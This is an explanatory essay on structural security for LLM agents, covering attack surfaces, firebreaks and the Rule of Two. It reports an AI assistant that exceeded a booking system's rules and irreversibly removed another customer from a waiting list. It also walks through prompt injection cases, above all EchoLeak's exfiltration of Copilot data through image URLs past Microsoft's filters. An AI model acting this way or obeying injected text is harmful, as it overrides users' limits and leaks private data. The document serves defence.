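# Structural security design for AI systems: attack surfaces, firebreaks, dispersal and replication

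## What structural security design is and what it protects against

Structural security design arranges a system so that an attack or fault can do less harm, by controlling which parts can reach each other and where data is stored. This protection does not depend on anyone recognising the attack. Similarly, a firebreak, a strip of cleared ground in a forest, holds back a fire whatever started it and whether or not anyone has noticed it.

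Software engineers have four common measures of this sort. They can shrink the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can put data into a system, take data out or trigger an action. They can add firebreaks, which are barriers that stop damage in one part of the system from spreading to another. They can disperse data, splitting it into pieces at different sites so that a set number of pieces is enough to rebuild it. They can also keep copies, as replicas or backups. A replica is a live copy that stays in step with the original, including its errors and deletions, while a backup preserves an earlier state so that someone can restore it.

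All four are older than today's AI systems. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends them for systems built around large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Gutfraind and Bier want designers to treat the model as a possible adversary. It may malfunction inside the system, or it may attack from outside, either as an intruder's tool or as the intruder itself.

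The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, has described examples of both. In August 2026, ASD (2026) commented on a press report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. With no attacker involved, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In a notice from May 2026, ASD (2026) said that malicious actors now build models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools.

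The choice of security measure depends on whether the threat starts outside or inside the system. An outside intruder has to find a way in, so every exposed entry point matters. A model inside the system is already past the entry points and usually has working credentials, so what those credentials give it access to matters more.

### The catalogue behind the four measures

The measures come from *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023), which lists more than 110 strategies that are each used in at least two fields. Gutfraind classed 39 of them as structural and only ten as reactive, meaning that they detect an event or respond to it. Some ten years before publishing the list, he had interviewed specialists in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that both groups relied on the same strategies, including layered defence and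 robust design.

Three entries in the version that Gutfraind and Bier print matter most here. One is to compartmentalise a system so that damage cannot spread, or to create firebreaks in a system that already exists. The option of changing an existing system is important in practice because few organisations can start afresh. Another entry, dispersed storage, is to spread a critical resource over several sites so that no single event causes total loss. That wording also covers keeping whole copies at several sites, but the risk from theft is very different for whole copies than for pieces.

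The remaining entry, on minimising the "area or time of impact", is the broadest. It covers keeping the attack surface small, so that less is exposed to the hazard, and shortening the period of danger. For example, if a password expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour.

### Structure and detection

The usual alternative is detection. A filter blocks text that matches a known pattern, and a classifier, usually itself a trained model, sorts inputs into harmless and malicious. Either one works only if it recognises the attack. Structural strategies, as Gutfraind describes them, are passive and always present, and they do not try to anticipate an event, although a designer may build in some knowledge of its likely type or size. Reactive strategies act around the time of the event and do not change the system's basic design.

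The line between structural and reactive strategies can be blurry, because both can stop damage from spreading. Gutfraind classifies automatic containment as reactive because it acts when something happens. So a network that engineers have permanently divided is structural, while software that disconnects a machine after an alarm is reactive. Unlike the divided network, the software fails if the alarm fails.

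Gutfraind and Bier see a place for both structural security and detection. They think structural, passive measures usually suffice for small systems of low value. Detection becomes worthwhile as the system grows in value or complexity, or where the detecting software is cheap to build and leaves enough time to intervene. The case for putting structure first is stronger for language models than for most software because of how these models process their input.

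### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output, which on its own is only text, causes actions. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as one that reads email and one that sends it. The model writes a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result, such as the text of five emails, to the model's input. The model uses everything in its input so far to write its next request, and this loop repeats until the task is finished.

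The weak point is the step that adds the result, because those five emails may come from anybody and they land in the same input as the user's instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives inside a document or web page that the model reads while working.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to fix properly. He compares it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately,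 so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It takes one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same way. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give instructions priority. These steps help, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

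Filters also struggle because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like an ordinary follow-up about a restructuring. Its routine action items include a request for an employee's name and address, and a claim that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI writes that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch attacks this developed, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

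The company assumes that some attacks will succeed. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds no matter how convincing the customer is.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models would make structural defences unnecessary. OpenAI reports that models have become less vulnerable to crude injected commands as they have become smarter, and that in most known attacks on ChatGPT, the model refused because of its safety training. This is a company's account of its own product, and it leaves out any attacks the company didn't notice. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent defences, argues that models that follow instructions better are also more susceptible to injection, because injected commands are instructions too. These claims could both be true of different attacks, but neither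 justifies designing a system on the assumption that the model will refuse every attack.

Structural design can limit which actions are possible, but it cannot separate good uses of a permitted action from bad ones, so a person or a model has to judge those. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads online advice to install a software package that looks relevant but is malicious. Installing packages is part of the agent's job, so a rule against it would make the agent useless, but a rule that allows it lets the attack through.

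Tight limits also make agents less useful. If an agent must fix its whole plan before it reads any outside text, an attacker cannot change the plan, but the agent cannot adapt it if a tool turns out to be out of date. Xiang and colleagues therefore accept that models will make some security decisions. They would show such a model only narrow, structured information and ask it one constrained question, such as whether a proposed change of plan is malicious. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) presents the work of eleven researchers who acknowledge the same trade-off and whose patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

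### Boundaries and permissions

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a line in a system where data and requests that cross it should be checked before anyone relies on them. The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker or a fault can damage or disclose once that component has failed or been taken over. A failure domain is a set of components that one event can disable together.

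Blast radius and failure domain are easy to confuse. Suppose a shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds, and the order database and its backup are in the same cloud account. The assistant's blast radius includes the orders and the refund money. If its credentials also allow it to delete the backup, the blast radius includes the backup too, even if nobody intended it. The database and the backup would share a failure domain even if the shop had no assistant, because losing the cloud account would mean losing both.

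David C advises planning for the worst case by assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a suggestion from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, a shop's assistant should not have access to the refund tool while it reads a stranger's email, because the shop would not give a stranger that tool.

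Trust boundaries tend to be missing where text looks internal. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists internal tools that trust a model's commands, and programs that pass its output to other systems without validating it. According to RAND, most real failures begin in the code that connects the components rather than in the model, though its guide gives no figures for this.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a small test of six agents that sent each other messages and had written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Four of the six still left their assigned role under at least one attack. They could not tell an injected instruction from another agent's message, because both arrived as text through one channel. The researchers then had each agent sign its messages cryptographically and had recipients quarantine anything unsigned. The success rate of injection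 between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. This trust boundary does not require the recipient to judge what a message means. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so it will still be valid if an attacker has taken over the sender through a poisoned document.

Much of this thinking goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, who set out eight design principles that textbooks still teach:

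- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not let security depend on keeping the design secret.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the permissions the task needs.
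- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

Least privilege is the most common principle in advice about agents because it directly reduces the blast radius. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, puts privilege first among its categories of risk. When ASD announced the guidance, it advised organisations to introduce agents in stages, confine them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their permissions. Complete mediation in effect requires checks at every trust boundary, and least common mechanism reduces what can fail together.

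In the 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A company wants something close to this when it lets an agent running somebody else's model read its email. The paper is about unauthorised use and modification, so it is a better guide to attack surfaces and firebreaks than to dispersal and replication, which draw more on reliability engineering.

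### What each measure changes

Gutfraind and Bier start from the standard formula for risk:

R = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

Here i ranges over all possible adverse events, fᵢ is how often event i occurs in a year, and cᵢ is the damage it does each time, so R is the expected damage per year. The paper does not apply the formula to the four measures one by one, but the formula shows well how they differ.

Suppose the shop faces three kinds of event, with invented frequencies and costs. An injected email makes the assistant leak customer records twice a year, at a cost of £300,000 each time. A fault destroys the database once in 50 years, at a cost of £5 million. A thief copies the whole database from storage once in a century, also at a cost of £5 million.

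| Design | Leak through the assistant | Destruction | Theft from storage | R per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 × £300,000 | 0.02 × £5m | 0.01 × £5m | £750,000 |
| Half the outside text kept away from the assistant | 1 × £300,000 | 0.02 × £5m | 0.01 × £5m | £450,000 |
| Firebreaks: the assistant reaches a tenth of the records | 2 × £30,000 | 0.02 × £5m | 0.01 × £5m | £210,000 |
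| Second full copy at another site | 2 × £300,000 | 0.04 × £50,000 | 0.02 × £5m | £702,000 |

The smaller attack surface lowers f for the leak, but each leak is as bad as before. With the firebreaks, the assistant is fooled just as often but gives away less each time.

The second copy has a more mixed effect. With two sites, faults happen twice as often, but each costs only the £50,000 needed to restore the data from the other site, which saves £98,000 a year. However, a thief can now get all the data from either site, so the expected loss from theft rises by £50,000. Dispersed storage can avoid part of this tradeoff, since a thief may need several pieces to learn anything.

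The saving also depends on the two copies failing independently. If one administrator's password opens both sites, an attacker who steals it can destroy both, and c for that event is again £5 million. Engineers call the loss of several supposedly independent parts through one shared weakness a common-cause failure.

### Why the numbers are hard to get

Gutfraind and Bier introduce the formula mainly to explain why it is hard to use for language models. The sum requires a complete list of the things that can go wrong, and nobody has one for a general-purpose model. It also requires a frequency for each event, and these systems are too new and too complex for a record to have built up. Adversaries add to the difficulty by adapting. The table's figures are based on the assumption that closing off half the outside text halves the number of leaks, but an attacker who notices may send twice as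 much through what remains.

Prompt injection experiments do not fill the gap, although they produce precise percentages. The 31% and 2.8% in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* are shares of attempts that succeeded. Calculating f also requires the number of attempts a real system will face in a year, which models that automate attacks are likely to increase. The attempts in a test may also be too easy. Xiang and colleagues complain that benchmarks use fixed attacks that are not tuned to the defence under test. They add that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require the agent to change its plan or permissions, so a rigid defence looks less restrictive there than it would in use.

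It is easier to put a limit on c than to predict how often attacks will succeed. Nobody can say how often someone will fool the shop's assistant next year, but the list of its permissions shows which records it could leak and how much it could refund. The cost of a leak is still guesswork, even though its maximum extent is known. This favours measures that reduce c, at least where the permissions are written down and enforced by something other than the model.

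The 2025 paper presents a catalogue of strategies and an argument, but no security experiment. The one application it cites concerned false statements by a system that answered questions from a knowledge base, and did not look at attackers. Reviewers in that study judged 15% of the catalogued strategies highly promising and new to the project, while another 31% were already in use or had already come up. Gutfraind and Bier also expect their approach to become less useful as data accumulates, because estimates of frequency may then point to cheaper protection than general strategies can.

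They also warn about piling up safeguards. Overlapping safeguards cost money, make a system harder to understand and can introduce new ways to fail, as happened in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They recommend refining a prototype over several rounds and trimming the safeguards until they complement each other. Backups can create the same problem in software. A backup service has to read everything it copies, so an organization that installs one to survive the loss of its database also creates a component whose blast radius is the whole database.

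## Firefox and the cost of exposed code when language models find the flaws

A web browser has an unusually large attack surface because it runs code from strangers. Any page can contain scripts, images, fonts and video, and the browser needs separate code to process each of them. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so anyone can search it for flaws. In 2026, Mozilla and Anthropic both described what happened when Anthropic's Claude language models searched it.

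### How Claude searched the code

In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. They first tested whether the model could reproduce flaws that people had already reported. It reproduced many, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new flaws in the current version.

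Anthropic started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts in web pages. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three researchers confirmed it. By the time they had submitted the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each case. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports.

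Of the 22 vulnerabilities, 14 were high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148. Most of the other reports described real bugs that were not security flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in total.

Mozilla then built its own search system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Its engineers had tried older models, which read the code and reported anything suspicious, but too many of the reports were wrong. The new system tells an agent that a certain part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The agent can run the test, so it can drop an idea that doesn't work before an engineer spends time on it. Mozilla ran many of these searches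 in parallel. Each search targeted one file and ran on a temporary virtual machine. Mozilla also had to remove duplicates, rank the findings, and write and review the fixes, with more than 100 people contributing code.

### How many flaws, and how serious

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the other 152 bugs, outside researchers reported 41 and Mozilla found 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview and the rest with other models or older techniques.

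A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and processes that the code can reach. An attacker therefore usually needs two flaws, one to take over the code that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox.

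To compare the difficulty of finding flaws with that of exploiting them, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had reported and asked the model to write working attacks. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 in total and produced two successes. Both worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections.

Outside researchers had previously found several ways out of the sandbox that all relied on altering certain shared objects in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla responded with a structural protection, freezing those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its logs also record many attempts by the models to use this route, all of which failed.

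The totals are a poor guide to how secure Firefox is. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, point out that software companies do not have to publish the flaws they find themselves, so a company that publishes more can look worse. Mozilla has also changed how it counts internally discovered memory flaws. It used to group many under one public entry and now gives each its own.

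### Measuring an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, had other objections to counting bugs, which they set out when Windows Server 2003 was new. A count leaves out the flaws that nobody has found, and it treats a trivial flaw like a disastrous one. They proposed counting the opportunities for attack instead. The measure is a weighted sum:

attack surface = Σ wᵢ

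Here i ranges over every feature of a running system that attackers are likely to use, such as open network connections, background programs, user accounts and files that anyone can change. The weight wᵢ is higher for features that are more useful to an attacker. For example, a background program scores 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A program with both properties scores 2.1, which falls to 0.4 if an administrator removes them.

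Howard and colleagues applied the measure to Windows with and without the changes recommended in Microsoft's security checklists for its web server, IIS. The checklists called for disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions. With these changes, the score of Windows NT 4.0 with IIS fell by about a third, from 598.3 to 395.4. The score of Windows 2000 started lower and fell by about a tenth, from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm, which spread by itself from server to server, did not affect machines in these configurations.

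That last observation is encouraging, but it concerns one worm, and most of the other support in the paper is anecdotal. The scoring is also rough, since an open connection scores the same whether or not the program behind it has administrator rights. The paper warns against comparing Windows with Linux by score, because the two have different features and face different threats. It also suggests paying more attention to the separate categories than to the total. Two systems can have the same total when one has too many open connections and the other has too many administrators.

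Manadhata and Wing's later metric has a more general rule for the weights. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, in *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, divide the damage an attacker could do with a resource by the effort needed to do it. The metric adds up these ratios separately for three kinds of resource:

- methods, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send it out;
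- channels, such as network connections;
- data items, such as files that the program reads or writes.

Nobody can observe damage or effort directly, so the metric estimates how much damage a method could do from its privileges, and the attacker's effort from the access rights needed to call it. Suppose a method with administrator rights has a damage value of 10. It adds 10 to the attack surface if anyone can call it, with an effort value of 1, but only 2 if callers must log in first and that raises the effort to 5. These values are invented, but anyone measuring a real system also has to choose the values.

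Manadhata and Wing used the metric to compare two open-source file transfer programs, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. ProFTPD had the smaller attack surface for methods, Wu-FTPD had the smaller one for data, and the two were equal for channels. The metric doesn't combine these three results, so neither program has the smaller attack surface overall. An administrator who mainly fears that someone will take over the server through its code would choose ProFTPD, while one who worries more about what attackers could do through the server's files would choose Wu-FTPD.

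Manadhata and colleagues proved that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks in their model. The proof does not show that real attackers break into higher-scoring programs more often. The file-transfer comparison cannot show this either, because it scored the programs but did not record break-ins.

Neither metric measures how many flaws are in the code behind an entry point. Firefox would have scored about the same before and after the April fixes, although it was presumably safer afterwards. Fixing flaws and exposing less code are therefore separate ways to reduce the risk, and the argument about language models is largely about how much to rely on each.

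### Ways to expose less

The most thorough way to shrink an attack surface is to remove a feature, which also removes its flaws, including those nobody has found. Old features can be risky to keep. Mozilla fixed several high-severity flaws, one of them 20 years old, in its code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. Few websites now use XSLT, but the flaws also exposed people who never needed it, because an attacker's page could use it. The drawback of removing a feature is that someone usually still depends on it.

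Switching a feature off by default is gentler, because those who need it can turn it back on. Windows 2000 came with IIS running, and many people whose machines caught Code Red or a similar worm, Nimda, had no idea they were running a web server. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* reports that one of its three authors was among them. Firefox applied the same idea in version 153, which stops browser extensions from reading files on the user's computer unless the user allows it. But as Howard and colleagues note, a system that starts with everything off can become as exposed as any other if its owner turns enough features on.

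A third option is to authenticate before parsing, which means checking who sent some data before doing any complicated work on it. Parsing turns incoming bytes into something a program can use, and a mistake there can give control to the sender. In October 2026, Schneier on Security (2026), Bruce Schneier's blog, carried a warning about flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. In one common setup, an attacker without an account could trigger them before any of the website's own code ran, so a login page written in PHP would not have helped. The check would have to happen earlier, for example in a gateway that turns away unknown devices. Strangers could then attack only the gateway. Browsers can't use this measure much, because people want to visit sites they have never seen before.

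Cutting dependencies applies the same logic to third-party code. A program that needs to open one type of image may include a library that handles ten, and an attacker can send it any of the ten. Dropping the library, or building it without the other nine formats, removes code that the program's developers may never have read. Where Firefox cannot do without certain third-party libraries, it runs them in a sandbox of their own, which leaves the code exposed but limits the harm it can do.

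Rewriting code in a memory-safe language keeps the feature and removes a class of flaws. In C++, the programmer has to make sure that code never uses memory it has released, a mistake called use-after-free. Rust, a language that Mozilla helped to develop, checks this automatically in ordinary code. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), 77 of the 108 high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox 159 were use-after-free flaws, the kind Claude found in its first 20 minutes. That 71% is only a rough guide to what a rewrite might prevent, and a rewrite can introduce new mistakes. Mozilla says it cannot stop all its other work to rewrite decades of C++.

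The Windows scores come closest here to measuring an effect, but they don't separate one technique from another because the checklists changed services, accounts and permissions together. The scores also measure how much less the systems exposed, not how many attacks that prevented.

### Whether cheap flaw-finding makes surplus code a bigger liability

Security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, then surplus attack surface has become "10-100x more of a liability". Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes him and agrees, adding that organisations now have much less time to remove code and permissions they don't need. They have always had some, and could put off removing them for years because attackers were unlikely to exploit them first.

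A simple model shows when Dai Zovi's multiplier holds. Suppose attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaw. Attackers find it at rate a, and defenders find it and get a fix installed at rate d. If both rates stay constant, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is installed is a / (a + d). The rates below are invented.

| Situation | a | d | Flaws attackers reach first |
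|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap searching | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Only attackers 100 times faster | 100 | 9 | 92% |

If both sides speed up equally, attackers find the same share of flaws as before, but sooner. Their share rises if only they speed up, about fivefold when they work ten times as fast and ninefold when they work 100 times as fast, and it cannot exceed 100%. Dai Zovi's factor fits the short run better, because attackers at first find flaws ten or 100 times as fast.

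The model supports his advice more strongly than it supports his number. Suppose a program has 100 flaws spread evenly through its code, and its developers delete half the code. In the first row of the table, this removes five flaws that attackers would have found first, and in the last row it removes 46. Deleting code helps in every row, and it doesn't require the developers to find the flaws before attackers do.

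His premise covers exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and Anthropic's March results gave some reason to doubt the part about exploiting them. Finding flaws cost about a tenth as much as turning them into attacks, and the attacks that worked did not have to get past the sandbox. Anthropic expected that gap to close soon.

By autumn the gap had narrowed considerably. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It broke into all six Firefox releases it tried, sandbox included, for about $1,000, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The same approach failed against Google's Chrome at a cost of roughly $100,000. The two Firefox tests are not directly comparable, because GLM 5.3 could see security fixes that Mozilla had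 made public but not yet delivered to users. Each break-in also required a flaw that nobody had published, which the model found itself.

### The case that defenders will win

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws cheap to find will favour defenders in the end. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Until recently, defenders relied heavily on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing covers some code much better than the rest. Attackers could spend months of expert work on the poorly covered code, and they needed only one flaw. Once a model can find any flaw an expert can, defenders can search all of the code cheaply, and attackers gain much less from those months of work.

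As evidence, Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, nor one that only the model could have found. The second observation matters because the argument would fail if there were an endless supply of strange new flaws. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

The flaws had not run out six months later. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 of them, and Mozilla credited OpenAI with reporting 41. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its newer model had found 81, some of which may be among those fixed in Firefox 159. These figures don't refute Mozilla, because the change in counting rules makes releases hard to compare and better models will find flaws that earlier ones missed.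 But the number of flaws is finite only in code that stays the same, and Firefox keeps changing. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it arrives. It also acknowledges that programmers who use AI could produce code too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

### Software that never gets the fix

Finding a flaw before attackers do protects users only once the fix is running on their machines. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In September 2026, Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the time available to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately" because AI systems are good at this kind of comparison.

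Mozilla has responded by shortening the delay and revealing less. It moved to a faster release cycle in September. After Epoch AI's test, it said that it would try to avoid making fixes for different layers of defence visible at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker who works out a flaw in the page code from one fix would then have fewer clues to a flaw in the sandbox. Mozilla also keeps some of its tests private until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

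These steps depend on a large security team and automatic updates, and much other software has neither. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on older software in which defenders can find flaws but cannot reliably patch them. In a mathematical model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AI similarly shrinks the vulnerable surface only where defenders can repair the flaws they discover. Where they can't, d in the table stays close to zero however good the search becomes, and attackers reach nearly every flaw first.

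Some Firefox users are in this position too. Version 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or earlier, or on macOS 10.14 or earlier. Mozilla directs people with those systems to an older edition, which it will update until March 2027. After that, when someone finds a flaw in code that both editions share, Mozilla may fix it only in the new one, and attackers could use the published fix as a clue to where the flaw is in the old one.

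Mozilla's optimism therefore seems reasonable for software that has a well-staffed maintainer and updates quickly, although Epoch AI's test succeeded even there, during the delay between fix and update. Dai Zovi's argument is strongest for other software. An organisation that cannot patch an old system can often switch off the parts it doesn't use or stop strangers connecting to it, and it can do both without knowing where the flaws are.

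## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the combination of private data, outside content and a way out

Mozilla could remove each of Firefox's flaws by correcting a mistake in its code. An assistant that reads email has a weakness that is harder to correct, because it has to read text from strangers. In June 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could steal internal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. The attack required one email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything.

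### How the data got out

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone can email a mailbox that it searches.

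The data moved in four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search picked up the email and placed it in the model's input beside internal files.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information from its input and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
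4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the attacker's server.

Data could leave Copilot through the screen that displayed its answers. A designer who checked only its list of tools might have missed this, because Copilot could not send email by itself.

The researchers got past all three protections Microsoft had put along this path: a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that let the browser load images only from a list of permitted sites.

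An attacker could have taken anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question. The blast radius was therefore everything the employee could read, although a single answer could leak only what was in the model's input at the time.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source leads the model to data that the source isn't authorized to see. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, blamed the same lack of separation between instructions and data that David C describes (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). CaMeL and similar designs are meant to add that separation.

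### How Microsoft rated and fixed it

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and then completed the repair on its own servers. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. As far as Aim knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack in the meantime.

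GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored it 7.5 (high). In the assessments behind these scores, both judged that the attack was simple and required neither an account nor any action by the victim. Only Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could tamper with some data.

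Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and three days after publication the US cyber security agency, CISA, recorded no exploitation. This assurance depends heavily on Microsoft's own checks, because victims would probably not have noticed an attack. The employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image, in an answer that did not mention the attacker's email (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

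Microsoft did not publish the details of the fix. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public reports, write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) set out its general approach, which distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. The classifier is probabilistic. A rule that prevents Copilot from summarising files with a certain confidentiality label is deterministic, and so is code that blocks a known way of sending data out. Like OpenAI, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed, and says it designs its systems so that these should do no harm. EchoLeak succeeded because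 the measures meant to contain a successful injection also had gaps.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the pattern behind EchoLeak and many earlier cases. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data;
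- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control;
- a means of communicating with the outside that could carry the data away.

An attacker can't steal private data from an agent that has none, or instruct an agent that never reads the attacker's text. If the agent has no way to send data out, the data stays where it is. Willison lists 17 cases of this combination between April 2023 and June 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The makers fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

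Those makers could do this because they controlled the whole product. Many users now assemble their own agents with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but the combination can have all three properties. Sometimes a single tool has all three. GitHub's MCP tool could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code and publish proposed code changes.

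Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turned the idea into a design rule. It allows an agent to have at most two of three properties within a session, a stretch of work that starts with none of the text from earlier sessions. The properties are processing untrustworthy input (A), having access to private data or sensitive systems (B), and changing something or communicating externally (C). If a task requires all three in one session, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

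Meta gives three hypothetical agents, each of which restricts a different property:

| Agent | Untrustworthy input (A) | Private data or sensitive systems (B) | Changes and outside communication (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Searches the web | Has the user's details | Books only after the user confirms, and opens only addresses that come from trusted sources |
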